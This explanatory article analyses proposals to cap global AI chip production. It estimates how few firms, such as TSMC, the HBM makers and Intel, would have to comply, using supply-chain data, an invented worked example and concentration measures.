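# How few firms would have to comply to cap the world's supply of AI chips

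## What goes into an AI chip, and what would a cap on supply limit?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. AI developers and cloud companies install these chips in data centres, often tens of thousands at a time, and the number they can get limits how much computing they can do. A supply cap would limit how many AI chips, or how much computing power in new chips, manufacturers may make in a year. So far, supply caps have only been proposed. The proposals rely on the fact that almost every advanced AI chip passes through the same few firms before it reaches a server, so a cap on world output might need the cooperation of very few companies.

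### From design to server

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, with AMD, Google and Amazon some way behind. None of them owns a plant that could make the chips, so they order from a foundry, a firm that makes other companies' designs in its own plants (fabs). For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

TSMC makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. It prints the circuit onto them using photomasks, which carry the layout. The finest patterns also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Fabrication takes hundreds of sequential steps, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and contamination or a machine fault along the way can ruin part of a wafer. Each wafer is then tested and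 cut up, giving dozens of working logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data quickly to the logic die. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the logic and memory using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), its version of advanced packaging, which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. Epoch is a research institute that estimates chip production from company accounts and analysts' reports.

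After final assembly and testing, the package goes onto a circuit board. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the boards into servers, along with ordinary processors and networking equipment, which a cap on AI chips would not limit.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The designer must also obtain the memory at least 8 weeks ahead, because it has to be on hand when packaging starts. These lags are modelling assumptions, and Epoch's pages give different figures for logic. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its quarterly data gives 12 weeks, while its *Methodology* gives 10, counted from the finished wafer, with a range of 8 to 14. By these figures, a cut in logic wafers would take two to four months to reduce shipments, and a cut in packaging would take about two.

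### Why a limit at one stage limits the whole

A finished AI chip contains logic and memory joined by packaging, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. A designer with spare logic dies and no memory has nothing to sell. The formulas that Epoch AI uses to convert chips into components, turned around, give the largest number of chips N that a year's inputs allow:

N = y × min(W × d, C × k, M ÷ m)

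Here W is the number of logic wafers, and d is the number of chips that each wafer can supply with working dies. C is the number of packaging wafers, and k is the number of packages that fit on each. M is the supply of HBM in gigabytes, and m is the number of gigabytes in one chip. Output is multiplied by y, the share of packages that survive packaging, because the logic and memory in a failed package are lost. The smallest of the three terms inside the bracket limits output, so extra supply of the other two does not increase it.

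In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers took 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines quickly, and memory became the constraint. By Epoch's estimate, the same four companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch reported that all three memory makers were effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Regulators didn't cause these shortages, but a regulator would produce the same effect by holding the supply of one input below market demand.

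According to Epoch's estimates, the four designers used only 10 to 12% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. A cap on all advanced wafers would therefore do little to limit AI chips, because their designers could outbid phone makers for the remaining supply. A cap at the logic stage would have to apply specifically to wafers that carry AI dies. HBM and CoWoS capacity go almost exclusively into AI chips, so capping the total output of either would come close to capping AI chips.

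Stockpiles would also weaken any cap for a while. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200 chips at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024 ahead of American export controls. Buyers who expected a cap would have good reason to stockpile too.

### Where the idea comes from

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that computing power has four properties that make it easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people:

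- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.
- It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because one can count chips and measure their speed.
- Very few firms make it.

The last two matter most for a cap on production. Detectability, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, concerns data centres, which chips reach only after any production cap has been applied. They also warn that the concentration of the supply chain could change.

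In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues describe an early version of the cap, which they call a "compute quota". This regulation would limit how much AI computing power manufacturers may produce each year, so that safety work has time to catch up. They consider it crude. It would raise prices, which would be hardest on users who already struggle to pay. It would also discourage investment in new plants, and since a plant takes years and many billions of dollars to build, lifting the quota later might bring no extra chips for several years. Nor would it let a government decide who gets the chips. A limit on output can in theory raise manufacturers' profits, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that it would here, because the few firms in the market can already set high prices. If profits fall, they expect persistent opposition from the firms.

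The paper's alternative is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all leading AI chips and release them at a chosen pace. Paying market prices would preserve the incentive to build plants. The reserve would need a lot of public money for chips that lose value quickly, and it would give sweeping power to whoever ran it. The paper's nineteen authors disagree about whether any such mechanism is desirable.

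*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the quota as a clause in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far more capable than people could lead to human extinction. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of HBM and logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and would track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Where monitoring is not feasible or not in place, production of AI chips would stop until the body declares the arrangements acceptable.

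Paragraph 7 of the draft treaty lets an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The Council acts by consensus, so either country could block a cap. Scher and colleagues give no number. They want room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, without a surplus of chips or plants that would let a country leave the treaty and build a dangerous system quickly. Sastry and colleagues' quota is instead meant to slow AI down, which the draft treaty does mostly through limits on training and research. A cap that guards against sudden withdrawal can be set near the rate at which old chips wear out, but setting one to slow AI requires a judgement about what pace is too fast.

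The notes to Article VI include a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling both prove infeasible. A ban would remove the risk of new chips being diverted, but it would also prevent all their useful applications. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

Other proposals differ mainly in who allocates the quotas. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that countries such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan allocate quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinated through a treaty or an alliance of chip producers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists fab inspections to check that plants make no more than a maximum number of chips, and verified shutdowns of particular plants. These measures become harder to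 carry out as more countries learn to make advanced chips, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) treats today's concentration of production as an asset that governments should preserve.

### How a cap differs from tracking, export controls and limits on use

Even people who want AI treaties rarely propose capping chip production. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals and found production caps in only two. Six included tracking chip production.

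Tracking chips means recording where each one goes, without limiting how many are made. A cap would require some of the same records, because enforcing it means counting the chips produced.

Export controls restrict where chips and their components can be sold. When American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, sales to China fell sharply and much of the memory went to American designers instead. Nvidia's share of world HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because of this shift and partly because its newer chips carry more memory. The HBM market roughly doubled over the same period, from about $18 billion to $35 billion, according to Micron. Controls on finished chips can come too late to affect output. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had already built 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips when new restrictions blocked their sale in April 2025.

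Limits on use apply after chips are installed. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Under such rules, chips could be made at any rate, provided that inspectors could monitor them all. A cap on supply can be enforced without knowing what anyone computes, but for the same reason it restricts chips for hospitals as well as for AI laboratories.

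A cap would also apply only to new chips. It would not affect the frontier AI chips that already exist, which number 20.2 million according to an Epoch count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. It also would not stop software from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, so they want limits on research as well. If new chips were capped but research was not limited, AI would still advance, but more slowly.

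### What to count

Paragraph 7 refers to "total annual production of AI chips" without giving a unit. The obvious reading is the number of chips, which inspectors could count, but chips differ in memory and speed. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while its newer B300 has 288 and is much faster. Under a cap on the number of chips, designers would put more silicon and memory into each package, and computing power would keep rising even if the number of chips didn't.

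Wafers are harder to inflate, and foundries already count them. But the number of working chips from each wafer depends on die size and on yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts typical yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, so a plant that moved from the bottom of that range to the top would get 70% more chips from the same wafers. Moving to a finer manufacturing process, as Nvidia is doing with its Rubin chips, also puts more computing power on each wafer.

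A cap on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would affect little besides AI chips, because HBM is used almost nowhere else. But one million B300s contain enough memory for 3.6 million H100s, so a cap in gigabytes would encourage designs that do more computation per gigabyte. A cap in dollars, the unit Epoch uses to measure HBM supply, would be worse because the amount of memory it allowed would change with the price.

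That leaves computing power, which is closest to what a cap is meant to limit. Scher and colleagues measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They chose this measure because speed matters more than any other property of a chip, including memory, though their limit on unmonitored clusters covers both. Measuring computing power this way can miss the gains from lower numerical precision. Their companion measure, total processing performance, multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives the H100 a score of 15,824. A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would get the same score, even though developers who train at low precision could get far more work out of it.

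Inspectors at a factory also could not count computing power directly, only wafers, packages and memory stacks. A workable cap would probably set a limit in H100-equivalents per year and convert it into an allowance of each component for each chip design, updating the conversions whenever a new chip came out or yields improved. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar calculation for a current policy. American licences to export the H200 to China require proof that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and testing that claim means converting the number of chips into the amounts of HBM, packaging and logic wafers they require.

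## How can one count the firms whose compliance would be enough?

Arguments for controlling the chip supply usually begin with a list of firms. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from such a list that monitoring production is feasible. Scher and colleagues reason similarly, but add that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. A list may be enough for monitoring, because inspectors mainly need to know where to look. To judge a cap, one also needs to know how many chips the world could still make if some of the listed firms complied and everyone else kept producing.

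### The counting rule

For any group of firms that agree to comply, one can add up the AI chips per year that the other firms could support at each stage (logic, memory and packaging). The smallest of these sums is the uncapped remainder, the number of AI chips that firms outside the cap could still make in a year. The smallest sum sets the limit because those firms would still need all three stages to make AI chips.

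In symbols, the remainder left by a complying group S is:

R(S) = the minimum, over all stages j, of the sum of K(i, j) for every firm i outside S

K(i, j) is the number of AI chips per year that firm i could support at stage j, after converting wafers or gigabytes into chips. A set of firms S is sufficient if R(S) falls below a chosen target.

The right target depends on the cap. If the complying firms may together supply enough for L chips and the remainder is R, world output can reach L + R. A regulator who wanted no more than 60 chips in total and expected a remainder of 10 would therefore allow the complying firms 50. The cap can still hold if the regulator can predict the remainder, but the complying firms have to give up sales to make room for it. If the remainder alone exceeds the intended total, even a complete shutdown of the complying firms would not be enough.

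### An invented example

Suppose the world makes 100 AI chips a year. Two firms make the logic dies, one for 90 of the chips and the other for 10. Three firms make the memory, for 57, 22 and 21 chips. Two firms package the chips, one handling 85 and the other 15. Suppose also, for now, that no firm can increase its output.

| Who complies | Logic left | Memory left | Packaging left | Uncapped remainder |
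|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Large logic firm | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Large packaging firm | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Largest memory maker | 100 | 43 | 100 | 43 |
| Two largest memory makers | 100 | 21 | 100 | 21 |
| All three memory makers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Large logic firm and largest memory maker | 10 | 43 | 100 | 10 |

If the target is a remainder below 20, compliance by either the large logic firm or the large packaging firm would be enough. The two largest memory makers together fall just short of the target, so a regulator relying on memory makers would need all three. If the target is a remainder below 5, the regulator would need both logic firms, both packaging firms or all three memory makers.

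In the last row, the memory maker's compliance adds nothing, because firms outside the cap still have memory for 43 chips but can make only 10 logic dies. More generally, a group of firms is sufficient only if its compliance brings the remaining capacity at one or more stages below the target, and its members at any such stage would be sufficient on their own. The smallest sufficient group therefore always lies within one stage. One can find it by counting firms at each stage, largest first, until the others' total capacity falls below the target, and then choosing the stage with the lowest count.

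Compliance at a second stage can still be useful as insurance. A cap that relied on the large logic firm alone would leave 30 chips if the small logic firm expanded its output from 10 to 30. If the two largest memory makers also complied, the remainder could not exceed 21, and those two firms would hold it at 21 even if the large logic firm broke its promise.

The rule assumes that firms outside the cap can freely combine their parts. If some can't, because their designs don't fit together or a government forbids the trade, the true remainder is smaller. The remainder also has to be in the same unit as the cap. If that unit is H100-equivalents, ten outside chips with half the speed of an H100 count as five.

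### What concentration scores can and cannot show

Economists usually measure how few firms share a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. In the invented example, logic scores 90² + 10² = 8,200, packaging scores 7,450 and memory scores 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score, which is about 1.2 for logic, 1.3 for packaging and 2.4 for memory. American competition agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

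Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled real scores for the AI supply chain as of July 2026. HBM scores 4,174, as in the example, which uses the actual split of sales. In the last quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21% (Counterpoint Research, *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, 2026). Advanced packaging scores 8,100, or about 1.2 equal firms, based on an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce that TSMC does 90% of it. EUV machines score about 10,000 because ASML is the only maker.

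Akimitsu cautions that the chip figures are mostly analysts' unaudited estimates of the 2025 market and change from quarter to quarter. Where a source lumps small firms together, Akimitsu does not square their combined share, so the score is a lower bound. The packaging score is 90², or 8,100, and would be 8,200 if a single rival had the other 10%. Leading-edge logic has no score, only an older estimate that 92% of fabrication takes place in Taiwan. Akimitsu also warns that a high share may not give a firm power over prices if new firms can easily enter or if the buyer is powerful.

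Even with perfect data, the number of equal firms would not measure how many firms must comply. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000, and one where a single firm has 70% and thirty others have 1% each scores nearly the same, 4,930. If only the largest firm complies, 50% of supply remains in the first market and 30% in the second. If a second firm also complies, nothing remains in the first market, but 29% remains in the second.

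The two measures can diverge, as they recently did in the HBM market. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix's share had fallen to 50% and Micron's to 18%, while Samsung's had risen to 33% (the figures are rounded). The HHI on those shares is about 3,900, or 2.6 equal firms, so the market had become less concentrated. But the combined share of the two largest makers had grown. Judged by sales alone, their compliance would have left 21% of supply uncovered at the end of 2025 and about 18% by mid-2026. With a target of 20%, the number of memory makers required would have dropped from three to two, even though control was becoming more dispersed as measured by the HHI.

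Electricity regulators ran into a similar problem. Perkehodstev, Lave and Blumsack (2002), in *Pivotal Oligopoly in Electricity Markets*, reported that market monitors at two American grid operators, California ISO and PJM, admitted that the usual concentration measures did not reliably predict when sellers could exercise market power. The monitors used a residual supply index instead. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using Residual Supply Index*, defines it as total supply minus the largest seller's supply, divided by total demand. If the index is below 1, the other sellers cannot meet demand without the largest seller. In the invented example, the index would be 0.10 for the logic stage and 0.43 for the memory stage.

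A grid operator wants a high score, so that no seller can force up prices by holding back power, while a regulator planning a cap wants a score near zero. Both calculate the score the same way, except that the regulator must do so at several stages and take the lowest result. Electricity monitors also learned to look beyond the largest seller. Perkehodstev and colleagues found that prices could still be highly elevated when two to four firms were jointly indispensable, even if none was indispensable alone. California ISO's *Analysis of Structural System-Level* competitiveness accordingly removes several of the largest suppliers at once and varies how many, much as the table above does with the memory makers.

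### Current share and potential capacity

Sheffrin's formula uses supply capacity, whereas the HHI uses market shares, which are based on sales. For a cap the difference is large, because the cap would change what firms outside it choose to make. Chips would become scarce, and buyers would pay capable outsiders to switch from other products and to build new lines. Something like this is already happening in the memory shortage. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have offered to finance SK Hynix's expansion, including new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

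K in the counting rule should therefore be a firm's potential capacity, which is the sum of what it makes for AI chips now, what it could switch from other products, and what it could build by the year in question.

Switching alone can overturn the result of the example, even if no firm's current AI chip sales change. Suppose that the small logic firm also makes phone processors, on wafers that could carry dies for another 40 AI chips. Its potential capacity is then 50, so if the large logic firm complies, 50 chips remain instead of 10. Adding the largest memory maker, which made no difference before, now lowers the remainder to 43. The large packaging firm's compliance still leaves 15, so it is now the only firm that can meet a target of 20 alone.

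How much capacity firms could switch to AI chips varies by production stage. In Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, AI chips take nearly all CoWoS and HBM capacity but only a small part of advanced logic capacity. A packaging firm outside the cap that already works for AI designers therefore has little other CoWoS capacity to switch. A foundry outside the cap may make many phone and PC wafers and could switch that capacity to AI chips, so its share of today's AI chips could badly understate the threat to the cap.

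At the memory stage, the potential newcomers have no HBM share. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Counterpoint Research lists only three sellers of HBM, but its DRAM figures for the second quarter of 2026 also include China's CXMT, with 10% of sales, and Taiwan's Nanya, with 2%. Stacking memory dies well enough for AI chips is difficult, and selling DRAM does not prove that a firm can do it. But the zero in the table for all three memory makers holds only if no other DRAM maker learns how.

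Samsung's recent history shows that a firm's sales can be a poor measure of how much it could supply. Its HBM share was 15% in the second quarter of 2025 and had more than doubled a year later. LaPedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, quotes Counterpoint's explanation that restrictions on exports to China held Samsung back in the first half of 2025, and that its newer HBM3E memory then performed strongly. A regulator who relied on the 15% figure would probably have underestimated what Samsung could supply within the year.

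Expansion can be faster still. Epoch AI, drawing on SemiWiki and TrendForce, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much. If the small packaging firm in the example grew at that rate, its 15 chips would become about 72 in two years. An outsider would probably grow more slowly than TSMC, which already had customers and engineers. Even so, any estimate of the remainder needs a date, because a set of firms that is sufficient this year may not be sufficient in two years.

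Market shares can also make a firm look more indispensable than it is. Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, according to industry data from around 2021. But these are fairly simple machines, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China all make them too, so others could perhaps raise output if Japan stopped selling. A market share is at best a first hint that a firm is a chokepoint, meaning that other firms at its stage could not soon replace its output if it refused to supply.

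American export law already contains a similar test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, as of June 2026, officials can assess whether foreign suppliers undermine an American control imposed for national security. The foreign item must be of comparable quality and available to the country in question in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. For countries that the rules class as controlled, such as China and Russia, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet the country's military needs. The threshold therefore depends on the control's purpose, as the target for a cap would.

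The procedures also cover controls that fail the test. Normally the Secretary of Commerce lifts the control or approves the disputed licence. The President may keep the control in place for national security reasons, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to remove the foreign source. If the remainder were too high, the organisers of a cap would face much the same choice between giving up the cap and bringing in more of the firms outside it.

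### Firms, plants and governments

The rule counts firms because a firm decides what its plants make and for whom. Counts of other things give different answers and are easily confused with a count of firms. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) refers to fewer than 20 fabs necessary for making AI chips, but that is a count of places to monitor, and a single firm may own many of them.

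Supply is more concentrated when counted by country than by firm. The three HBM makers are headquartered in two countries, South Korea and the United States, whose shares in late 2025 were 79% and 21%. Counting by country raises the HHI from 4,174 to 6,682, equivalent to about 1.5 countries with equal shares. Akimitsu finds a much wider gap between the firm and country figures for developers of leading AI models. Provisional figures for 2026 put their HHI at around 500 by firm and about 5,500 by country.

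The counting rule cannot use Akimitsu's figure for leading-edge logic, 92% in Taiwan, because it describes where fabs are rather than who owns them. It would include a rival's fab in Taiwan and leave out a TSMC fab abroad. The smallest set of firms also may not require the fewest inspections or involve the fewest governments. If the large logic firm in the example had fifteen plants in three countries, a cap would need the consent of one company, but inspectors would have to visit fifteen sites and might need permission from three governments.

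## Would TSMC's compliance alone be enough?

If a cap had to rely on one firm, TSMC would be the best candidate, because it dominates both logic and packaging. On the evidence available in late 2026, its compliance alone would probably hold down world output for a year or two. TSMC's compliance is less likely to be enough from about 2028, because Intel and several assembly firms plan to have large packaging lines by then. Samsung and Intel already have enough advanced logic capacity to make AI chips in quantity if they gave up other products.

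### TSMC's share and the chips it makes

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced logic production, meaning production on 3 nm and 5 nm processes, including the 4 nm lines that belong to the 5 nm family. Analysts often quote the same 90%, but their figure may include older 7 nm lines, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of 85% to 95%.

News reports more often give TSMC's share of all foundry revenue, which TrendForce put at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). This figure is a poor guide to AI chips because it includes cheap chips for televisions and power supplies and leaves out the processors Intel makes for itself.

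TSMC makes the logic dies for all the main American AI chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use its 5 nm process family, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also lists Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Meta's lower-volume MTIA as 3 nm chips.

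### Could other foundries' wafers replace TSMC's?

TSMC makes 90% of AI chips, but a cap on TSMC alone could leave much more than the remaining 10% or so uncapped, because other foundries could switch wafers from other products to AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers were available worldwide for chips produced in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 400,000 of them, or 12%. If TSMC made 90% of the total, other firms made about 335,000. If those firms had made only AI chips, their wafers would have covered about 83% of what the four designers used.

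The result depends heavily on TSMC's exact share, because Epoch estimates TSMC's wafers from revenue and prices, then uses that share to scale up to a world total rather than counting the other firms' wafers. With TSMC's wafers held constant, the other firms would have about 530,000 wafers if TSMC's share were 85%, which is more than the four designers used, and about 160,000 if it were 95%, or 40% of what the designers used.

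These are also counts of wafers, and other foundries would probably get fewer good AI chips from each one. AI dies are large, so a single defect wastes a lot of silicon, and a process that works well for small phone chips may have a low yield for AI chips. If the other foundries' yield were half of TSMC's, their 335,000 wafers would replace only about 168,000 of TSMC's, or 42% of what the four designers used. A less dense process would also put less computing power on each die.

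Designers would have to adapt their chips too. Engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process, so to switch foundries they have to redo much of the layout, order new photomasks and test the result. This usually takes a year or more for a large processor. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is already preparing its AI5 and AI6 chips for both Samsung and TSMC, so it could shift its orders much sooner than a designer who had planned only for TSMC.

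Building new logic lines would take longer still. Even TSMC has to finish new cleanrooms before it can install more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for the next two years. So for the first year or two of a cap, the other foundries would be limited mostly to lines they already have or are about to open.

The current shortage partly tests how easily customers can leave TSMC. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* cites a report that TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that cloud companies told him TSMC's silicon was holding them back and that he should ignore the other constraints. Yet Samsung's foundry revenue fell 3.9% in 2025, to $12.6 billion, while TSMC's rose 36%, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's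 *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

Moving an AI chip to Samsung is probably hard, since buyers this short of chips would otherwise have done more of it. But new orders take years to turn into revenue, and TSMC's customers could expect its output to keep growing. Under a cap, they could no longer expect that growth, so they would have a stronger reason to pay for a redesign.

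### Samsung and Intel as foundries

Chiam and colleagues describe Samsung and Intel as TSMC's only competitors in advanced logic chips. If both also complied with the cap, little advanced capacity would remain outside it except in China, where SMIC makes AI chips mostly on older processes.

Samsung would be the harder of the two to leave out. It makes logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), does advanced packaging and is adding a fab in Taylor, Texas. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* presents this combination as Samsung's main attraction for AI customers, who could buy everything from one supplier. The combination also means that Samsung could in principle make a complete AI chip without buying logic, memory or packaging from a firm inside the cap.

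Samsung has done little of this so far. It has the Tesla orders, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, though that doesn't necessarily mean it makes Nvidia's main processors. Published production volumes for either customer are hard to find.

Samsung's advanced lines already supply one AI component, the HBM base die, which is the logic layer at the bottom of a memory stack. TrendForce attributes part of the growth of Samsung's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026 to these dies, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. Samsung could not treat all the wafers used for base dies as spare capacity for processors, because diverting them would cut the supply of memory that the processors need.

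Intel has large fabs but does very little manufacturing for other companies. Its foundry revenue from them was $307 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*. Even if all of that had come from advanced wafers at about $17,500 each, Epoch's estimate of TSMC's 5 nm price, Intel would have sold only about 17,500 wafers, less than a twentieth of the number the four AI designers used.

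To supply many more, Intel would have to make fewer of its own PC and server processors. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's newest process, 18A, will not reach normal industry yields before 2027. A customer that started redesigning a chip today might be ready at about the same time, so Intel matters more to a cap that has to last several years than to one that has to work next year.

### How much packaging TSMC controls

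Packaging leaves much less room for other firms, because AI chips already use most of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC supplied 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers for chips produced in 2025, of which the four designers used over 90%. Akimitsu uses TrendForce's estimate that TSMC has 90% of the world's advanced packaging. If that is right, all other firms together could process about 67,000 wafers a year.

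| Chips produced in 2025, approximate wafers | Advanced logic | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|
| World supply | 3,350,000 | 670,000 |
| Used by the four AI designers | 400,000 | 540,000 |
| Made or processed outside TSMC | 335,000 | 67,000 |
| Outside supply as a share of the designers' use | 83% | 12% |

On these figures, if TSMC had refused to make any AI chips in 2025, other firms could have supplied only about 12% of the four designers' output. Even if other foundries had filled all their lines with AI dies, there would have been nowhere to package most of the dies. The 12% is a rough estimate, since the 90% share comes from a different analyst and may not cover the same kinds of packaging. But even if the other firms had twice the estimated packaging capacity, packaging would still have limited supply much more than logic production.

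In May 2026, Epoch AI published a lower figure for the four designers' share of CoWoS, roughly 80 to 85%. The two figures mostly describe different periods. The "over 90%" covers all the chips produced in 2025, which TSMC began packaging in about November 2024, when the four designers were taking almost all of its CoWoS. The 80 to 85% describes their share after TSMC had expanded its lines during 2025. Epoch's two calculations also treat unfinished inventory differently, so they need not match exactly.

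Products other than AI chips are now using some of the new capacity. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports Morgan Stanley's forecast that server processors will use more of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2027. As they do, a cap on TSMC's total packaging output will limit AI chips less precisely, and regulators would need to know what each wafer was for.

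They would also need to know how much TSMC can package, which it does not disclose. Several estimates have reached the press in 2026:

- Mizuho Securities raised its forecast in July, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).
- Unnamed analysts raised theirs in a report covered by 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, from the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*.
- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, passed on market talk.
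- AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarised a Taiwanese press report.
- Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave industry estimates cited by TrendForce.

| Estimate of CoWoS wafers per month | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from analysts' reports | 90,000–110,000 | | |
| Analysts in 聯合新聞網, June 2026 | | 180,000 | 220,000 |
| Mizuho in TechNews, July 2026 | 140,000 | | |
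| Market talk in Chen, July 2026 | | at least 200,000 | |
| Taiwanese press in AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | 130,000 | | 260,000 |
| TrendForce in Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | over 106,000 | 227,000 (target) | |

The highest estimate for 2026 is more than 50% above the lowest. Some of the difference may come from timing, since some analysts give year-end capacity and others don't specify a month. Forecasts have also risen quickly. The analysts in the *United Daily News* report raised their forecast for the end of 2027 from 170,000 wafers a month to 180,000, and by October TrendForce was citing a target of 227,000.

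All the estimates show TSMC expanding fast, but it still cannot meet demand. TSMC called its CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" at its July 2026 earnings conference (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Counterpoint Research put the shortfall at about 20% in 2026 and 10% in 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*). The shortage is pushing customers towards the firms that could later undermine a cap.

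### Who else can package AI chips?

The most serious alternative is Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Intel sets small silicon bridges into the base of the package wherever two dies need to connect, instead of putting the logic and memory on one large interposer. Intel has made EMIB packages in volume since 2017, but the original version could not deliver enough power for the newest AI chips. A new version, EMIB-T, runs electrical connections vertically through the bridges to solve this.

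Google has reportedly chosen Intel's EMIB-T packaging over TSMC's CoWoS for its next AI chip, code-named Humufish, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, reports that the booking is for 2028. Chiam and colleagues say Amazon's Trainium is adopting EMIB too. Intel's finance chief has spoken of packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year, though Google and Amazon declined to comment, according to Jacobs, in *Intel is in talks with Google and Amazon to power AI chips*.

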